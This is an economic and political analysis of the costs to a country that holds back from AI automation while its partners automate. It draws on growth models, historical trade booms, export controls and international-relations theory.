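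More recent IMF work is less numerical. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) reports on a December 2025 workshop where experts discussed two possible five-year scenarios. AI improves rapidly in both, but in one, regulation, poor infrastructure and slow-moving organisations hold back its use, while in the other it spreads quickly through services and industry. Advanced economies are better placed to gain in either case. The scenarios help governments plan for different speeds of change, but they don't estimate what one country would earn by staying out.

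### What a long delay costs under full automation

Coefficient Giving's model is much simpler than those of the OECD and the IMF, but it is the only one in the table that goes all the way to full automation. Output is

Y = (K/f)^f × (L/(1−f))^(1−f)

K is machines, L is labour, and f is the share of tasks that machines do. In the central scenario, frontier economies take 15 years to automate fully, and developing countries follow the same path ten years later.

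The delay is so costly because growth is so fast once automation is complete. After 25 years, the late adopters have only just finished automating. If they had started on time, they would already have had ten years of growth at 18 percent, enough to multiply their income by 5.2. Even with the delay, they are far richer after 25 years than they are today.

In the model, a firm automates a task once a machine does it more cheaply than a worker, so automation comes later where wages are low and machines are expensive to run. If machines cost ten times as much relative to wages in one country as in frontier economies, and the cost of machines halves every three years, that country automates about ten years after they do.

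A country that holds back by choice delays adoption for as long as its ban lasts. If the ban were permanent, the gain it gives up would keep growing, and cheap imports would slow that growth but not stop it. In the two-country model with σ at 5, imports eventually add about 3 percent a year, but the country would still fall behind by a factor of almost four every ten years.

Coefficient Giving doubts that adding trade to its model would close much of the gap. If robots can do factory work, companies have little reason to move clothing factories to Ethiopia. Coefficient Giving expects demand to grow mainly for tourism and for the minerals and energy that automated economies need.

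The outlook is better if both the ban and the growth boom are temporary. Coefficient Giving describes a future in which growth at the frontier eventually slows. Late adopters then keep growing quickly until they catch up, although they never recover the income they missed. A rich country that lifted its ban after ten years might catch up faster than the model implies, because the machines would by then be much cheaper. But it would need enough electricity and people who knew how to run automated factories, and after a decade it might be short of both.

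## How the trading partners of industrial Britain and modern China fared

No country has yet automated most of its work, so economists can't test these models directly, but they can look at two earlier growth booms. In the nineteenth century, Britain and its neighbours learned to make cloth and metal goods far more cheaply. From the 1990s, Chinese factories began catching up quickly with the world's best. In both periods many trading partners grew much more slowly, and economists have tried to work out what those partners gained.

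### Cheaper manufactures in the nineteenth century

Williamson (2008), in *Globalization and the Great Divergence*, compiled the terms of trade of 23 countries outside the industrial core, from Italy and Russia to Brazil, Egypt and Siam. Most exported raw materials and food and imported manufactures such as cloth. Between the late 1790s and the late 1850s, the terms of trade of the countries outside East Asia rose to almost two and a half times their earlier level, so their imports became nearly 60 percent cheaper relative to their exports.

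The two-country model predicts a change in this direction, though better technology was only one cause. As European factories expanded, they needed more fibres, fuels and metals, and richer Europeans bought more coffee, tea and meat. Governments also lowered trade barriers. Railways and cheaper shipping helped both sides, because lower transport costs let exporters receive more for their goods while importers pay less.

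The terms of trade of these countries improved by about 1.5 percent a year, while British income per head grew by 1.2 percent a year between 1820 and 1870. But only the traded part of an economy benefits from better terms of trade. If a country exported a tenth of its output (an assumed share, not one of Williamson's figures), weighting the improvement by that share gives a gain in real income of about 9 percent over sixty years, whereas British income per head would double in that time at 1.2 percent a year.

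Some countries missed the boom because of what they bought and sold. China's terms of trade fell by four fifths between 1796 and 1821. It bought more and more opium at rising prices, while the prices of its silk, cotton and tea exports fell by 60, 71 and 79 percent between the 1780s and the 1880s. Cuba depended on sugar, and its terms of trade halved between 1826 and 1860.

For most of the others, the boom ended between 1860 and 1913. Industrial growth in Europe slowed, and decades of expensive raw materials had encouraged inventors there to find ways to use less of them. AI could speed up that kind of research.

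### Why incomes still fell behind

Better terms of trade did not stop these regions from falling far behind Western Europe. Williamson's figures for income per head, based on estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison and on wage data, imply the following.

| Region | Income as a share of Western Europe's, 1775 | The same, 1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Southern Europe | 75% | 47% |
| Eastern Europe | 70% | 42% |
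| Latin America | about 75% | 41% |
| Asia | about 56% | 20% |
| Africa | about 46% | 15% |

Income per head in Asia still grew by about 0.1 percent a year between 1820 and 1870. After those fifty years, people there were perhaps 5 percent better off, while people in Britain were about 80 percent better off.

Williamson thinks the price boom was partly to blame for the gap, for three reasons that *Problems of the Periphery in Federico and Tena's World Trade Data* summarises. As raw materials became more profitable, workers left manufacturing, where productivity might have grown faster. Landowners and mine owners grew rich and shaped public institutions to serve their interests. Raw-material prices also swing more than the prices of manufactures, which made these economies less stable.

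The evidence for this is indirect. The gap widened by about 27 percentage points on average before 1870, when the terms of trade were improving fastest, and by only about 5 points afterwards. But Europe was industrialising during those same decades, so the gap would have widened even without trade. Williamson also relies on statistical results for 1870 to 1939, when better terms of trade raised long-run growth in rich countries but not in poor ones. He assumes the same was true earlier.

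There is stronger evidence that unstable export prices hurt growth than that high ones do. Blattman, Hwang and Williamson (2004), in *The Impact of the Terms of Trade on Economic Development*, studied 35 countries between 1870 and 1939 and found that swings in the terms of trade mattered much more for growth than the long-run trend did. Foreigners invested far less in countries whose export prices were volatile. This suggests that a country that holds back from automation would do better with a range of exports than with one very profitable mineral.

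### How India lost its textile industry

India is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that cheap imports make a country richer. In the early eighteenth century, it was one of the world's major cloth exporters. India produced about 25 percent of the world's industrial output in 1750 but only 2 percent in 1900, according to *India's De-Industrialization Under British Rule*.

In a second 2008 paper, *Globalization and the Great Divergence*, Williamson traces India's cloth trade. In 1800 India still had net cloth exports equal to 6 or 7 percent of its home cloth market. By 1833 it was a net importer, and by 1877 foreign cloth made up 58 to 65 percent of the Indian market.

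Indian nationalists blamed British factories and British rule. But if cheap British cloth had been the main cause, India's terms of trade should have improved a lot, since cloth was becoming a major import. They rose by only 15 percent between 1800 and 1870, while those of the Middle East and Southeast Asia more than doubled. If India exported a tenth of its output, India's 15 percent gain was worth little more than 1 percent of its income.

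Williamson concludes that domestic problems mattered more in India than elsewhere. The Mughal empire broke up in the eighteenth century, and droughts became more frequent. Both probably made farming less productive and grain more expensive. Weavers spent much of their pay on grain, so their employers had to pay them more, and Indian cloth became harder to sell abroad. Indian textiles made up about 38 percent of the West African trade in the 1730s but 22 percent in the 1780s, before British factories could have done much damage.

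This explanation has its own weak points. Wage data from the period are sparse, and many historians now think that the states that succeeded the Mughals were more stable and prosperous than earlier accounts suggested. Parliament also hurt Indian weavers before the factories did, by shutting Indian cloth out of the English market in the early eighteenth century.

Comparing India with countries that Britain did not rule helps separate the effects of trade from those of colonial rule. Ottoman producers lost between 59 and 86 percentage points of their domestic textile market, about as much as Indian producers, who lost between 64 and 72. Mexican producers lost only 15 points. So a country could lose most of its textile industry without being a colony, although treaties with European powers limited Ottoman tariffs. An independent India might have protected its weavers, but its people would then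 have paid more for cloth.

Incomes are harder to explain than market shares. Broadberry, Custodis and Gupta, in *India and the great divergence*, estimate that Indian income per head was over 60 percent of the British level in 1600 and less than 15 percent in 1871. It fell steadily in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, then stabilised in the nineteenth, just as cheap British cloth was pouring in. (Even today, after decades of rapid Indian growth, it is only around a fifth of the British level once prices are taken into account.)

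Given the timing, imported cloth probably did not cause most of the fall. Colonial rule may still have contributed, since the East India Company was already conquering large parts of India in the later eighteenth century. The timing also does not show whether India would have industrialised under its own government. If it would have, colonial rule deprived Indians of far more than they could have gained from cheap cloth.

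### What China's growth did for other countries

Economists have detailed industry and trade data on China's boom, so they can try to isolate its effects. Hsieh and Ossa (2016), in *A Global View of Productivity Growth in China*, asked how incomes elsewhere would have changed between 1995 and 2007 if only Chinese productivity had changed.

They first estimated productivity growth in each Chinese industry, mainly from a survey that covers all state-owned plants and the large private ones. They compared the growth of output with the growth of labour and capital, then corrected for the use of parts and materials from other firms and for changes in which firms stayed in business. They put these estimates into a model of the world's 14 largest economies plus the rest of the world. The model has 14 industries that trade a lot and one that covers the rest of the economy.

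Unlike the models in earlier sections, this one allows a partner's growth to affect a country in two ways besides the terms of trade. China's growth can push a country out of high-profit industries and into less profitable ones. It can also drive local firms out of industries whose products differ a lot from firm to firm, so consumers lose choices they valued. Either effect can be a gain instead if the country moves in the opposite direction.

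Hsieh and Ossa ran the model once with a fixed number of firms, to represent the short run, and once with firms free to open and close.

| | Firms can open and close | Number of firms fixed |
|---|---|---|
| China's real income, 1995–2007 | +254% | +218% |
| Average for the rest of the world | −0.03% | +0.02% |
| Range across partners | −0.23% to +0.23% | −0.02% to +0.08% |

The effects on other countries are small mainly because they bought little from China. Even in 2007, Chinese goods made up only 1.3 percent of their total spending on average. The formula for what a country keeps, m × g / σ, gives a similar answer. If imports stayed at 1.3 percent of spending, growth matched China's, and the trade elasticity equaled the average that Hsieh and Ossa estimate, a partner would gain about 0.17 percent over the whole period.

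Rising Chinese wages again offset much of the fall in costs. Productivity did not grow noticeably faster in the industries where China exported most. If anything, it grew slightly faster where China had been a net importer, which is the kind of progress Samuelson warned about, but the losses to China's trading partners were tiny.

These results depend on the model. In an earlier version of the study, Hsieh and Ossa (2011, revised 2015) found an average gain of 0.1 percent, ranging from −0.1 percent in Germany to +0.9 percent in South Korea. They also point out that the model does not let China's total manufacturing workforce respond to productivity growth. In reality, millions of people moved from farms to factories, which held wages down and made Chinese exports cheaper but drew industries away from other countries. Even so, an error of one percentage point would be small compared with China's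 own gain of more than 200 percent.

### Larger gains once countries invest

Hsieh and Ossa leave out investment. If Chinese machines are cheap, a Peruvian mining company can buy more of them, and after some years Peru produces more. Zylkin (2016), in *Feeding China's Rise*, built a model that includes this effect and fitted it to data on trade, output and investment in 72 countries.

Zylkin then asked how other countries would have done if, between 1993 and 2007, China's productivity had grown and its trade barriers had fallen only as fast as in the rest of the world. The barriers matter because China's barriers on machinery and similar goods fell by about half. Without any change in investment, China's unusual boom raised real GDP in other countries by 0.28 percent. By 2007, extra investment had increased the gain to 0.48 percent. Once every country has finished adjusting, the gain reaches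 5.3 percent.

The extra investment comes from cheaper machines and China's demand for raw materials. Mines and large farms need a lot of capital, so investing in them became more profitable when China bought more ore and food. Three quarters of the extra capital comes from such differences in how much capital industries need, and resource-rich countries gain the most.

The table uses results from Zylkin's 2017 presentation of the same study. Its GDP figures are adjusted for prices in a way that captures changes in the terms of trade. The last column converts all later gains and costs into a constant percentage rise in consumption.

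| Country | GDP without extra investment | GDP in 2007 | GDP in the long run | Lifetime consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | −0.04% | +0.04% | +1.4% | −0.01% |
| Germany | +0.01% | +0.13% | +2.1% | +0.05% |
| United States | +0.18% | +0.24% | +2.0% | +0.19% |
| Australia | +0.43% | +0.73% | +8.0% | +0.60% |
| Peru | +0.52% | +0.75% | +11.0% | +0.72% |
| Vietnam | +2.42% | +2.64% | +7.1% | +2.06% |
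| All except China | +0.28% | +0.48% | +5.3% | +0.40% |

The long-run gain in GDP that Zylkin emphasises is more than ten times the gain without investment. But people have to consume less for years to pay for the extra machines, and most of the benefit comes much later. The average gain in lifetime consumption is only 0.40 percent, less than one and a half times the gain without investment. The 2016 paper put the gain in lifetime welfare higher, at 0.75 percent, still far below 5.3 percent.

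The long-run figure also depends on how costly it is to add machines quickly, and ranges from 3.9 to 8.9 percent under Zylkin's alternative assumptions. All of these figures are based on the assumption that nothing else changes after 2007, so that a mine built to supply China can keep doing so indefinitely.

Zylkin's estimates are closer to Hsieh and Ossa's than they first appear. When Zylkin leaves out the fall in Chinese trade barriers and keeps investment fixed, other countries gain 0.17 percent on average, and Germany, Italy and Japan lose slightly. With extra investment, all three gain slightly by 2007. Allowing countries to borrow from and lend to each other roughly doubles most countries' gains in that year.

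### How automation would differ

Chinese goods made up a small share of other countries' spending, which is the least useful part of this record for predicting the effects of automation. If several large economies automated together, a country might already be spending 20 percent of its income on their goods. In the two-country model with trade costs and σ at 5, a partner that grows as much as China did in Hsieh and Ossa's simulation then raises home's income by about 4.6 percent. That is twenty times the largest gain Hsieh and Ossa found, but still very small compared with the partner's own growth.

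Automation could also be much faster. At Britain's nineteenth-century growth rate, income per head doubles in about 58 years. China's income in Hsieh and Ossa's simulation doubles in less than seven, and an economy that grows by 18 percent a year doubles its output in just over four. Cheaper imports would arrive sooner, but workers and firms would have less time to adjust. The long-run gains in Zylkin's model are especially doubtful at that speed, because they build up slowly as countries invest to suit a settled pattern of trade. A country that spent ten years expanding its mines might find that its customers had since learned to use another material.

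Both booms were also fairly narrow. Britain's advantage was in manufacturing, and it needed other countries' cotton and food. China's productivity rose quickly in manufacturing but hardly at all in farming and mining, which is why Australia and Peru did so well. AI and robots could make a country better at office work, manufacturing, farming and mining all at once, which would leave its partners with less to sell it.

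China's partners weren't holding back from technology either. Many already used better technology than China did and kept improving it. Real GDP outside China grew by 65 percent between 1993 and 2007, and Zylkin attributes only about 1.2 percent of that growth to China's unusual boom. The rest came mainly from the countries' own investment and technology. A country that holds back from automation could still improve its other technology, but it would give up what may be the largest source of growth, and nothing in the Chinese record suggests that trade could replace it.

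India and the Ottoman Empire are closer to a country that holds back from automation, in that they bought factory-made cloth long before they had many factories. But few of their people had chosen to do without factories, and both were poor when the boom began. A rich country that held back would start with good schools, reliable courts and a wide range of industries. It would also be free to change its policy, unlike colonial India.

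Investment may help a country that holds back from automation less than it helped trading partners in either boom. Such a country could import ordinary trucks and lathes but not robots that replace their operators. Zylkin also leaves out foreign investment. In the nineteenth century, British savers invested in countries that exported raw materials, which helped those countries expand. If automated economies offer the highest returns, savers in countries that hold back may invest there instead.

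## How a country can grow richer and lose power

Peru gains from cheap Chinese machines whatever its neighbours gain, but military strength depends on what others have. A fighter aircraft is useful only if it can survive against the aircraft it would meet, so a country can double its air force and still be less safe if a rival's grows tenfold. Foreign research can help a country, as when a vaccine discovered abroad protects its patients, or harm it, as when a discovery makes the submarines it relies on easier to track. The terms of a deal depend heavily on how much each side would lose without it, so a country whose partner hardly needs the deal will usually get worse terms.

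### What a larger partner can afford

Suppose the home country and its partner start out the same size, and home spends 2.5 percent of its income on its armed forces. Then only the partner automates. The table uses the two-country model with free trade and σ at 5. Both countries' armed forces buy at the same world prices, so comparing their budgets in money is enough.

| Partner's output | Home's real income | Share of income the partner needs to match home's whole military budget | Share of income home needs to match a partner that spends 2.5% |
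|---|---|---|---|
| same as home's | unchanged | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| ×10 | +38% | 0.4% | 16% |
| ×100 | +113% | 0.06% | nearly 100% |

At 18 percent growth a year, the partner's economy expands tenfold in about 14 years (second row) and a hundredfold in 28 (third row). By then, home's army can buy more equipment than ever because imports have become cheaper. But after the hundredfold expansion, the partner could pay for an army of the same size with less than a tenth of 1 percent of its income. Home could match the partner's normal military spending only if its people gave up almost everything else.

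Comparing military budgets probably exaggerates how fast the balance would shift, since countries build up their arsenals over decades and a defender can often manage with less than an attacker. But the comparison leaves out quality, and automated research could make the partner's weapons much better. Home could exempt its armed forces from the ban on automation, though it would still need factories to make the drones or have to buy them from the countries it was worried about.

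### Whether one country could outgrow all the others

Tom Davidson takes this reasoning to its limit in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. In an argument he calls speculative, Davidson considers whether the leading country in AI could come to produce nearly all of the world's output, and so be able to dominate the others without attacking them.

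Countries today mostly grow at steady rates, so if two of them grow equally fast, their relative sizes stay the same. Once AI and robots can do nearly all work, the feedback loop between output and machines makes growth speed up as the economy gets larger. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time in years, and k sets the pace. An economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose one country starts with 60 percent of the two countries' combined output and grows by 2 percent a year, while the other starts with 40 percent and grows by 1.3 percent. The leader's share rises to 67 percent after 25 years, 78 percent after 40 and 96 percent after 49. (After 50 years the equation gives infinite output, so it must break down before then.)

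The equation treats each country as if it grew alone, so it leaves out trade, among other things. Countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States has about 25 percent of world output, so if it stopped trading, the countries with the other 75 percent could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore has to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world without trading with it.

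Davidson thinks the United States could come to produce more than half of world output, by analogy with Britain, whose share rose from 1 to 8 percent between 1500 and 1900. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would have about 72 percent of the total. The analogy is fairly weak, because Britain's rise took four centuries and ended far below half. On Davidson's figures, a bloc of the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia already produces about 50.5 percent of world output, though losing any one of them would put it below half.

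Such a bloc, or a single country, would still depend on outsiders for some essential goods. Chipmaking, for example, involves steps that only firms in particular countries can perform. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut everyone's output to a third. The leader could instead withdraw gradually, so that its output kept growing, though more slowly, while it learned to make what it used to import. If output doubled every year, a short period of slower growth would be a small sacrifice for lasting dominance.

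The objection Davidson finds most convincing is that technology spreads. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century partly by adopting what others had invented, and the Chinese AI model DeepSeek-R1 built on American training methods. Buyers can take a robot apart or train their own AI on the answers of a model they pay to use. The leader's companies would also want to sell abroad, because AI is most valuable when combined with factories, workers and raw materials, most of which are in other countries. American AI might direct workers building robots in a German factory, and the robots would then be in Germany. To prevent this, a government would have to forbid many profitable sales.

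Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. In the most likely version, the United States and its allies extend their controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. Members of this bloc might hesitate, because once they had left half the world behind, some members could do the same to the others. Davidson expects a shared ideology or binding commitments to overcome that fear.

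The spread of technology does little to help a country that holds back from automation keep up with its trading partners, because copying a technology helps only if the country uses it. Its partners could therefore outgrow it without blocking any sales.

In the published discussion of Forethought's essay, one reader argued that copying the leader's products would be too slow to help other countries. People need months or years to take apart a new product and learn to make it. If the leader were advancing at a hundred times the normal pace, the copy would be obsolete before it was finished, and a six-month lead would equal about 50 years of ordinary progress. The reader thought that even a small country with such a lead could outgrow the rest of the world, provided nobody attacked or blockaded it.

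Davidson replied that other countries would also have AI, either their own slightly older models or models rented from the leader, and that AI should speed up copying about as much as inventing. Much of the remaining disagreement was about how fast machines can build more machines. Davidson accepted that the leader would win if it owned more than half of the world's useful machinery before the others had comparable AI, but doubted that the stock of machines would be doubling every three months or faster that early.

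### How trade creates dependence

A partner can gain power over a country through trade alone, without outgrowing the whole world. In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways trade adds to a country's power. Trade strengthens the country by supplying goods it needs, including in wartime (the supply effect). It also gives the country power over any partner that would suffer if the trade stopped (the influence effect). That power is greater when the partner gains more from the trade and would find it harder to buy and sell elsewhere.

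Hirschman's main example was Nazi Germany's trade with its smaller neighbours to the south-east. In 1938 more than half of Bulgaria's trade was with Germany, while Bulgaria accounted for little more than 1 percent of Germany's. Germany often paid above the world price for these countries' crops, so they did gain from the trade. But the higher price also made it harder for farmers to find other buyers, and gave exporters a reason to press their governments to stay on good terms with Berlin.

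A country would lose its income gains from trade if that trade stopped, so its dependence on cheap imports grows with its gain from them. Both the gain and the dependence are easy to calculate in the two-country model, again with σ at 5.

| Partner's output | Home's loss of real income if trade stops | Partner's loss |
|---|---|---|
| same as home's | 16% | 16% |
| ×10 | 39% | 3.6% |
| ×100 | 60% | 0.6% |

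Before the partner automates, ending trade would hurt both countries equally, so neither could easily threaten to do it. After the partner expands a hundredfold, the home country would lose more than half its income if trade ended, while the partner would lose about as much as it does in a year of slightly weak growth.

Hirschman wrote about trade between pairs of countries. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) is about networks in which nearly everyone depends on a few hubs. One example is SWIFT, the system banks use to send each other payment instructions. A group of banks founded it in 1973 to replace telegrams. It served about 500 firms in 22 countries when it started operating in 1977, and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. Each new member made SWIFT more useful to join and harder to leave.

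A government with legal authority over a hub such as SWIFT can use it as a weapon, even though nobody designed it as one. It can monitor what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. The government also needs laws and agencies that let it do this. The United States can collect a great deal of information from internet companies on its territory, but it has no domestic institutions for cutting other countries off from the internet. To shut a country out of SWIFT, which has its headquarters near Brussels, it needs European cooperation.

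Other scholars, including Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, expected these imbalances to shrink as new hubs appeared. Farrell and Newman argue that hubs tend to reinforce themselves, at least for some years, because replacing one means persuading many users to move at the same time. They say goods that have many suppliers and need no network are an exception, and are hard to use as leverage.

Cheap shoes from automated factories fall under that exception, but AI services may not. If a country's hospitals, banks and warehouses all ran on one foreign company's model, the company's home government might be able to read their data or shut them down. A country that banned imported AI services along with automation at home would avoid much of this danger, but it might still buy tractors or hospital scanners that stop working without foreign software.

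### What the partner could take back

The loss of power doesn't make residents poorer until the partner uses its advantage. Suppose the partner's government taxes its exports at the rate that benefits its own residents most. In the two-country model, that rate is about 60 percent after a tenfold expansion, and home's gain from the partner's automation shrinks from 38 percent to 5 percent. After a hundredfold expansion, the rate is about 100 percent and home's gain falls from 113 percent to 19 percent. Home could win back part of the loss by taxing its own exports in return.

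The tax would raise the partner's own income by less than 3 percent in the first case and less than 1 percent in the second, so its government might not bother. It might care more about political concessions, such as a military base, a vote in an international organisation or an end to the ban on automation. It could back such a demand by threatening to stop all trade. Losing that trade would leave home 16 percent poorer than it was before the partner automated, so home would be better off making almost any concession that harmed it less.

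The United States already restricts other countries' access to AI chips. It began limiting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and Chinese companies responded in part by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to stop this. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), companies now need a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to firms headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

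The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned customers. The stated reason is the risk that buyers there will pass the chips on to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency responsible, describes the aim in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) as closing a way around existing restrictions, and says that the United States still wants the world to adopt its technology. Even so, Brazilian and Thai companies now need American permission to buy these chips because of the rivalry between the United States and China.

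In June 2026 the US government also restricted access to AI models, ordering Anthropic to limit foreign access to its most advanced ones on national security grounds (Mullick, 2026, *US restricts foreign access to Anthropic AI models*). Close allies were apparently not exempt. *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access to Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (Human Events, 2026) relayed a report that other G7 members would not get access, and *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (Dominican Republic Post, 2026) described the order as a new source of friction with them.

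In July the Trump administration was choosing which companies could use the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to two unnamed people cited in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report. A White House official denied that the government approves releases. The decisions concerned particular models and have not led to a lasting export rule. The November chip rule removed the export category for AI model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The Biden administration had created that category in January 2025 as part of a wider rule that the Trump administration chose not to enforce.

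A country that holds back from automation might not want these chips or models now, but the controls could still matter to it later. If it lifted its ban after ten years, it would need chips and have little to offer in exchange. Governments might also extend such controls to other goods they come to see as strategic, such as new medicines or machine tools. So far, though, the American controls are mainly about security and competition with China. They are evidence that a government will give up export sales to stay ahead, but not that it would use controls to extract money from a country that poses no threat.

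### What limits the partner's power

The export tax in the example works so well because home has only one supplier. If several automated economies made similar goods, home could switch, and a supplier that taxed its exports would mostly lose customers. Suppose σ between rival suppliers is 15, the value implied by *Recovering Credible Trade Elasticities from Incredible Trade Reforms*. A supplier with a small share of home's market would then do best with a tax of about 7 percent. A country can therefore protect itself by buying from several suppliers, even if this means paying a bit more. This protection fails if the suppliers act together, but their governments would have to agree to do so while competing for sales.

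Stockpiles let a country manage without imports for a while, and how long depends on the product. A lathe or a tractor can run for decades with spare parts, and metals keep indefinitely, but many medicines expire within a few years, and a foreign software service can stop the day it is cut off. Hirschman's supply effect includes using trade to build stockpiles. Economist Barry Eichengreen, writing for interest.co.nz, sees the effect today in countries' efforts to stockpile rare earths, make more of their own semiconductors and shift their trade towards friendly countries.

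Some countries sell things that even a much larger partner can't do without. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. In the discussion of Forethought's essay, Davidson suggested that ASML could bargain hard with the leading AI company, since it could wait six months and sell to the runner-up instead. The reader who had doubted the value of copying thought that a company with far superior AI would get around ASML, for example by hiring its staff or paying its suppliers to switch sides. Davidson expected this to take many months, because ASML's factories contain years of its suppliers' output. A mineral deposit with no substitute is harder to get around than a company. In the two-country model, a country whose exports have no good substitute gains in relative size as its partner grows.

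Allies can offer both protection and markets, and a group of countries that all hold back would have more to bargain with than any one of them. The June order to Anthropic suggests that an alliance with an automated economy is less secure. The order also raises doubts about Davidson's idea of a bloc that outgrows authoritarian rivals, since a bloc with barely half of world output can't risk alienating its members. A reader of Forethought's newsletter had already questioned how sharply the United States under its current government differs from authoritarian countries.

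Nuclear weapons weaken the link between economic size and military power. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either. As long as a country can strike back after an attack, a richer enemy can't safely force it to give up anything vital. Davidson agreed that the essay had overlooked this. One reply in the discussion was that a country with a large lead in technology might eventually find a way to destroy its rival's nuclear forces before they could be used.

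Most countries have no nuclear weapons, though an ally's weapons protect some of them. Nuclear deterrence also works mainly against invasion. No government could credibly threaten nuclear war over a 60 percent export tax, so a country could be safe from conquest and still lose most of what it had gained from cheap imports.

A large country may also pay less attention to a trading relationship than its smaller partner does. Hirschman (1978), in *Beyond asymmetry*, criticised the 1945 book for treating dependence as if it could only persist or deepen. The relationship matters far more to the smaller country, which therefore tends to work harder to reduce its dependence than the larger country does to maintain it. This may be less true when the larger country is automated, because it could assign AI agents to follow every minor trading partner closely.

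## Whether states respond to their own gains or to being outpaced

When the partner in the two-country model expands tenfold, the home country becomes 38 percent richer and the partner about 772 percent richer. Political scientists disagree about how a government would react to these figures. Realists, who see world politics mainly as a struggle for security, expect it to worry about the gap between the two gains. Liberal institutionalists, who think international rules and organisations help countries work together, expect it to care mostly about its own 38 percent gain.

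### The realist argument

Kenneth Waltz made the realist case in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), and Joseph Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, turned it against the institutionalists. The argument runs as follows:

1. No authority above states can protect them or make other states keep their promises. Realists call this anarchy.
2. A state that doesn't survive can't pursue anything else, so security comes first.
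3. A state can't be sure what its partners will want in the future, even if they are friendly now.
4. A partner that gains more from a deal can use the extra income to become more powerful.
5. States therefore compare their partners' gains with their own, and may turn down a deal that would have made them richer.

According to Waltz, a state that feels insecure has to ask "Who will gain more?" If two states split a gain two to one, the state with the larger share might use it to damage or destroy the other.

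Grieco calls states "defensive positionalists". Some of them may want to be first or enjoy seeing others lose, but in Grieco's reading of realism all of them are afraid of others getting ahead. Grieco expresses this in a formula:

utility = V − k × (W − V)

V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k measures how much the state minds the gap. If k is zero, the state cares only about its own gain. Grieco expects k to be higher towards an old enemy than towards a friend. It should be low between countries such as Norway and Sweden, which are confident they will never fight each other. But Grieco thinks k is above zero even between allies.

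### How little fear it takes to outweigh the gain

In the example, the gap between the two countries' gains is 734 percentage points. The gap outweighs home's own gain if k is above V / (W − V), which is 38 / 734, or about 0.05. A government with that k would give up one point of its own gain to narrow the gap by about 20 points.

| σ | Partner's output | Home's gain | Partner's gain | k above which the gap outweighs home's gain |
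|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ×10 | 108% | 558% | 0.24 |
| 5 | ×10 | 38% | 772% | 0.05 |
| 5 | ×100 | 113% | about 8,360% | 0.014 |
| 15 | ×10 | 12% | 859% | 0.014 |

Faster growth in the partner country makes the home country richer, but it widens the gap between them even more, so a weaker fear of being outpaced is enough to outweigh the gain. The percentages fairly measure power here only because the two countries start out the same size. A country of five million people next to one of 300 million would be far weaker whether or not either automated.

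Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, found two problems with Grieco's argument. One is that his formula contradicts his claim that a state will stay out of a deal if its partners are likely to gain more from it. In Lieshout's example, a state expects 25 units from a deal and its partner expects 60. According to Grieco's claim, the state refuses. But with a k of 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × (60 − 25) = 0.5, which is positive, so the state accepts.

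Grieco also ignores what happens if there is no deal. A state may hate that an ally will gain more than it does, but still join the alliance because a common enemy would otherwise destroy it.

This matters for automation because the partner can automate whether or not home trades with it. If home stopped trading after the tenfold expansion, it would be 16 percent poorer than at the start, while the partner would still be 741 percent richer. The gap would grow from 734 points to 757, because trade adds 54 points to home's income and only 31 to the partner's. Stopping trade therefore leaves home worse off whatever its k is.

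A government that fears being outpaced should therefore worry about the partner's automation rather than the cheap goods. Refusing to trade would help only if the home country supplied something the partner needed for automation, such as a rare mineral or chipmaking machines.

### Powell on gains that can be turned into force

Grieco's formula treats the fear of falling behind as part of what states want. Robert Powell (1991) showed that the same behaviour can come from states that care only about their own income. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a political scientist's blog post, explains that economists similarly distinguish a firm's goal from its behaviour. They assume that a firm maximises its profit whether it is a monopoly or has many competitors, even though it acts differently in the two markets.

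A simplified two-round example shows Powell's logic. Home and its partner each earn 10 per round if they don't trade. If they trade, home earns 12 and the partner 15. In the second round either country can attack, but it can win only if it earned more than the other in the first. The winner takes the loser's income for that round and pays the cost of fighting.

If fighting costs more than 12, which is home's income from one round of trade, the partner has no reason to attack. Home can trade safely and earns 24 over the two rounds, instead of the 20 it would earn without trade. If fighting costs less than 12, the partner attacks. Home then earns 12 in the first round and nothing in the second, so it would have done better to refuse the trade.

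Home may not know which case it is in. If it thinks the chance of an attack is p, it can expect to earn 24 − 12p by trading, which is more than 20 only if p is below one third. So a government that cares only about its own income might accept a partner's larger gain in one decade and refuse it in the next, because it thinks an attack has become more likely.

Keohane and Martin (1995) point out in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* that the realist John Mearsheimer first says states must be motivated mainly by relative gains, then admits that this may not hold when the threat of aggressive war is low. One such case is when both sides have nuclear weapons that would survive a first strike.

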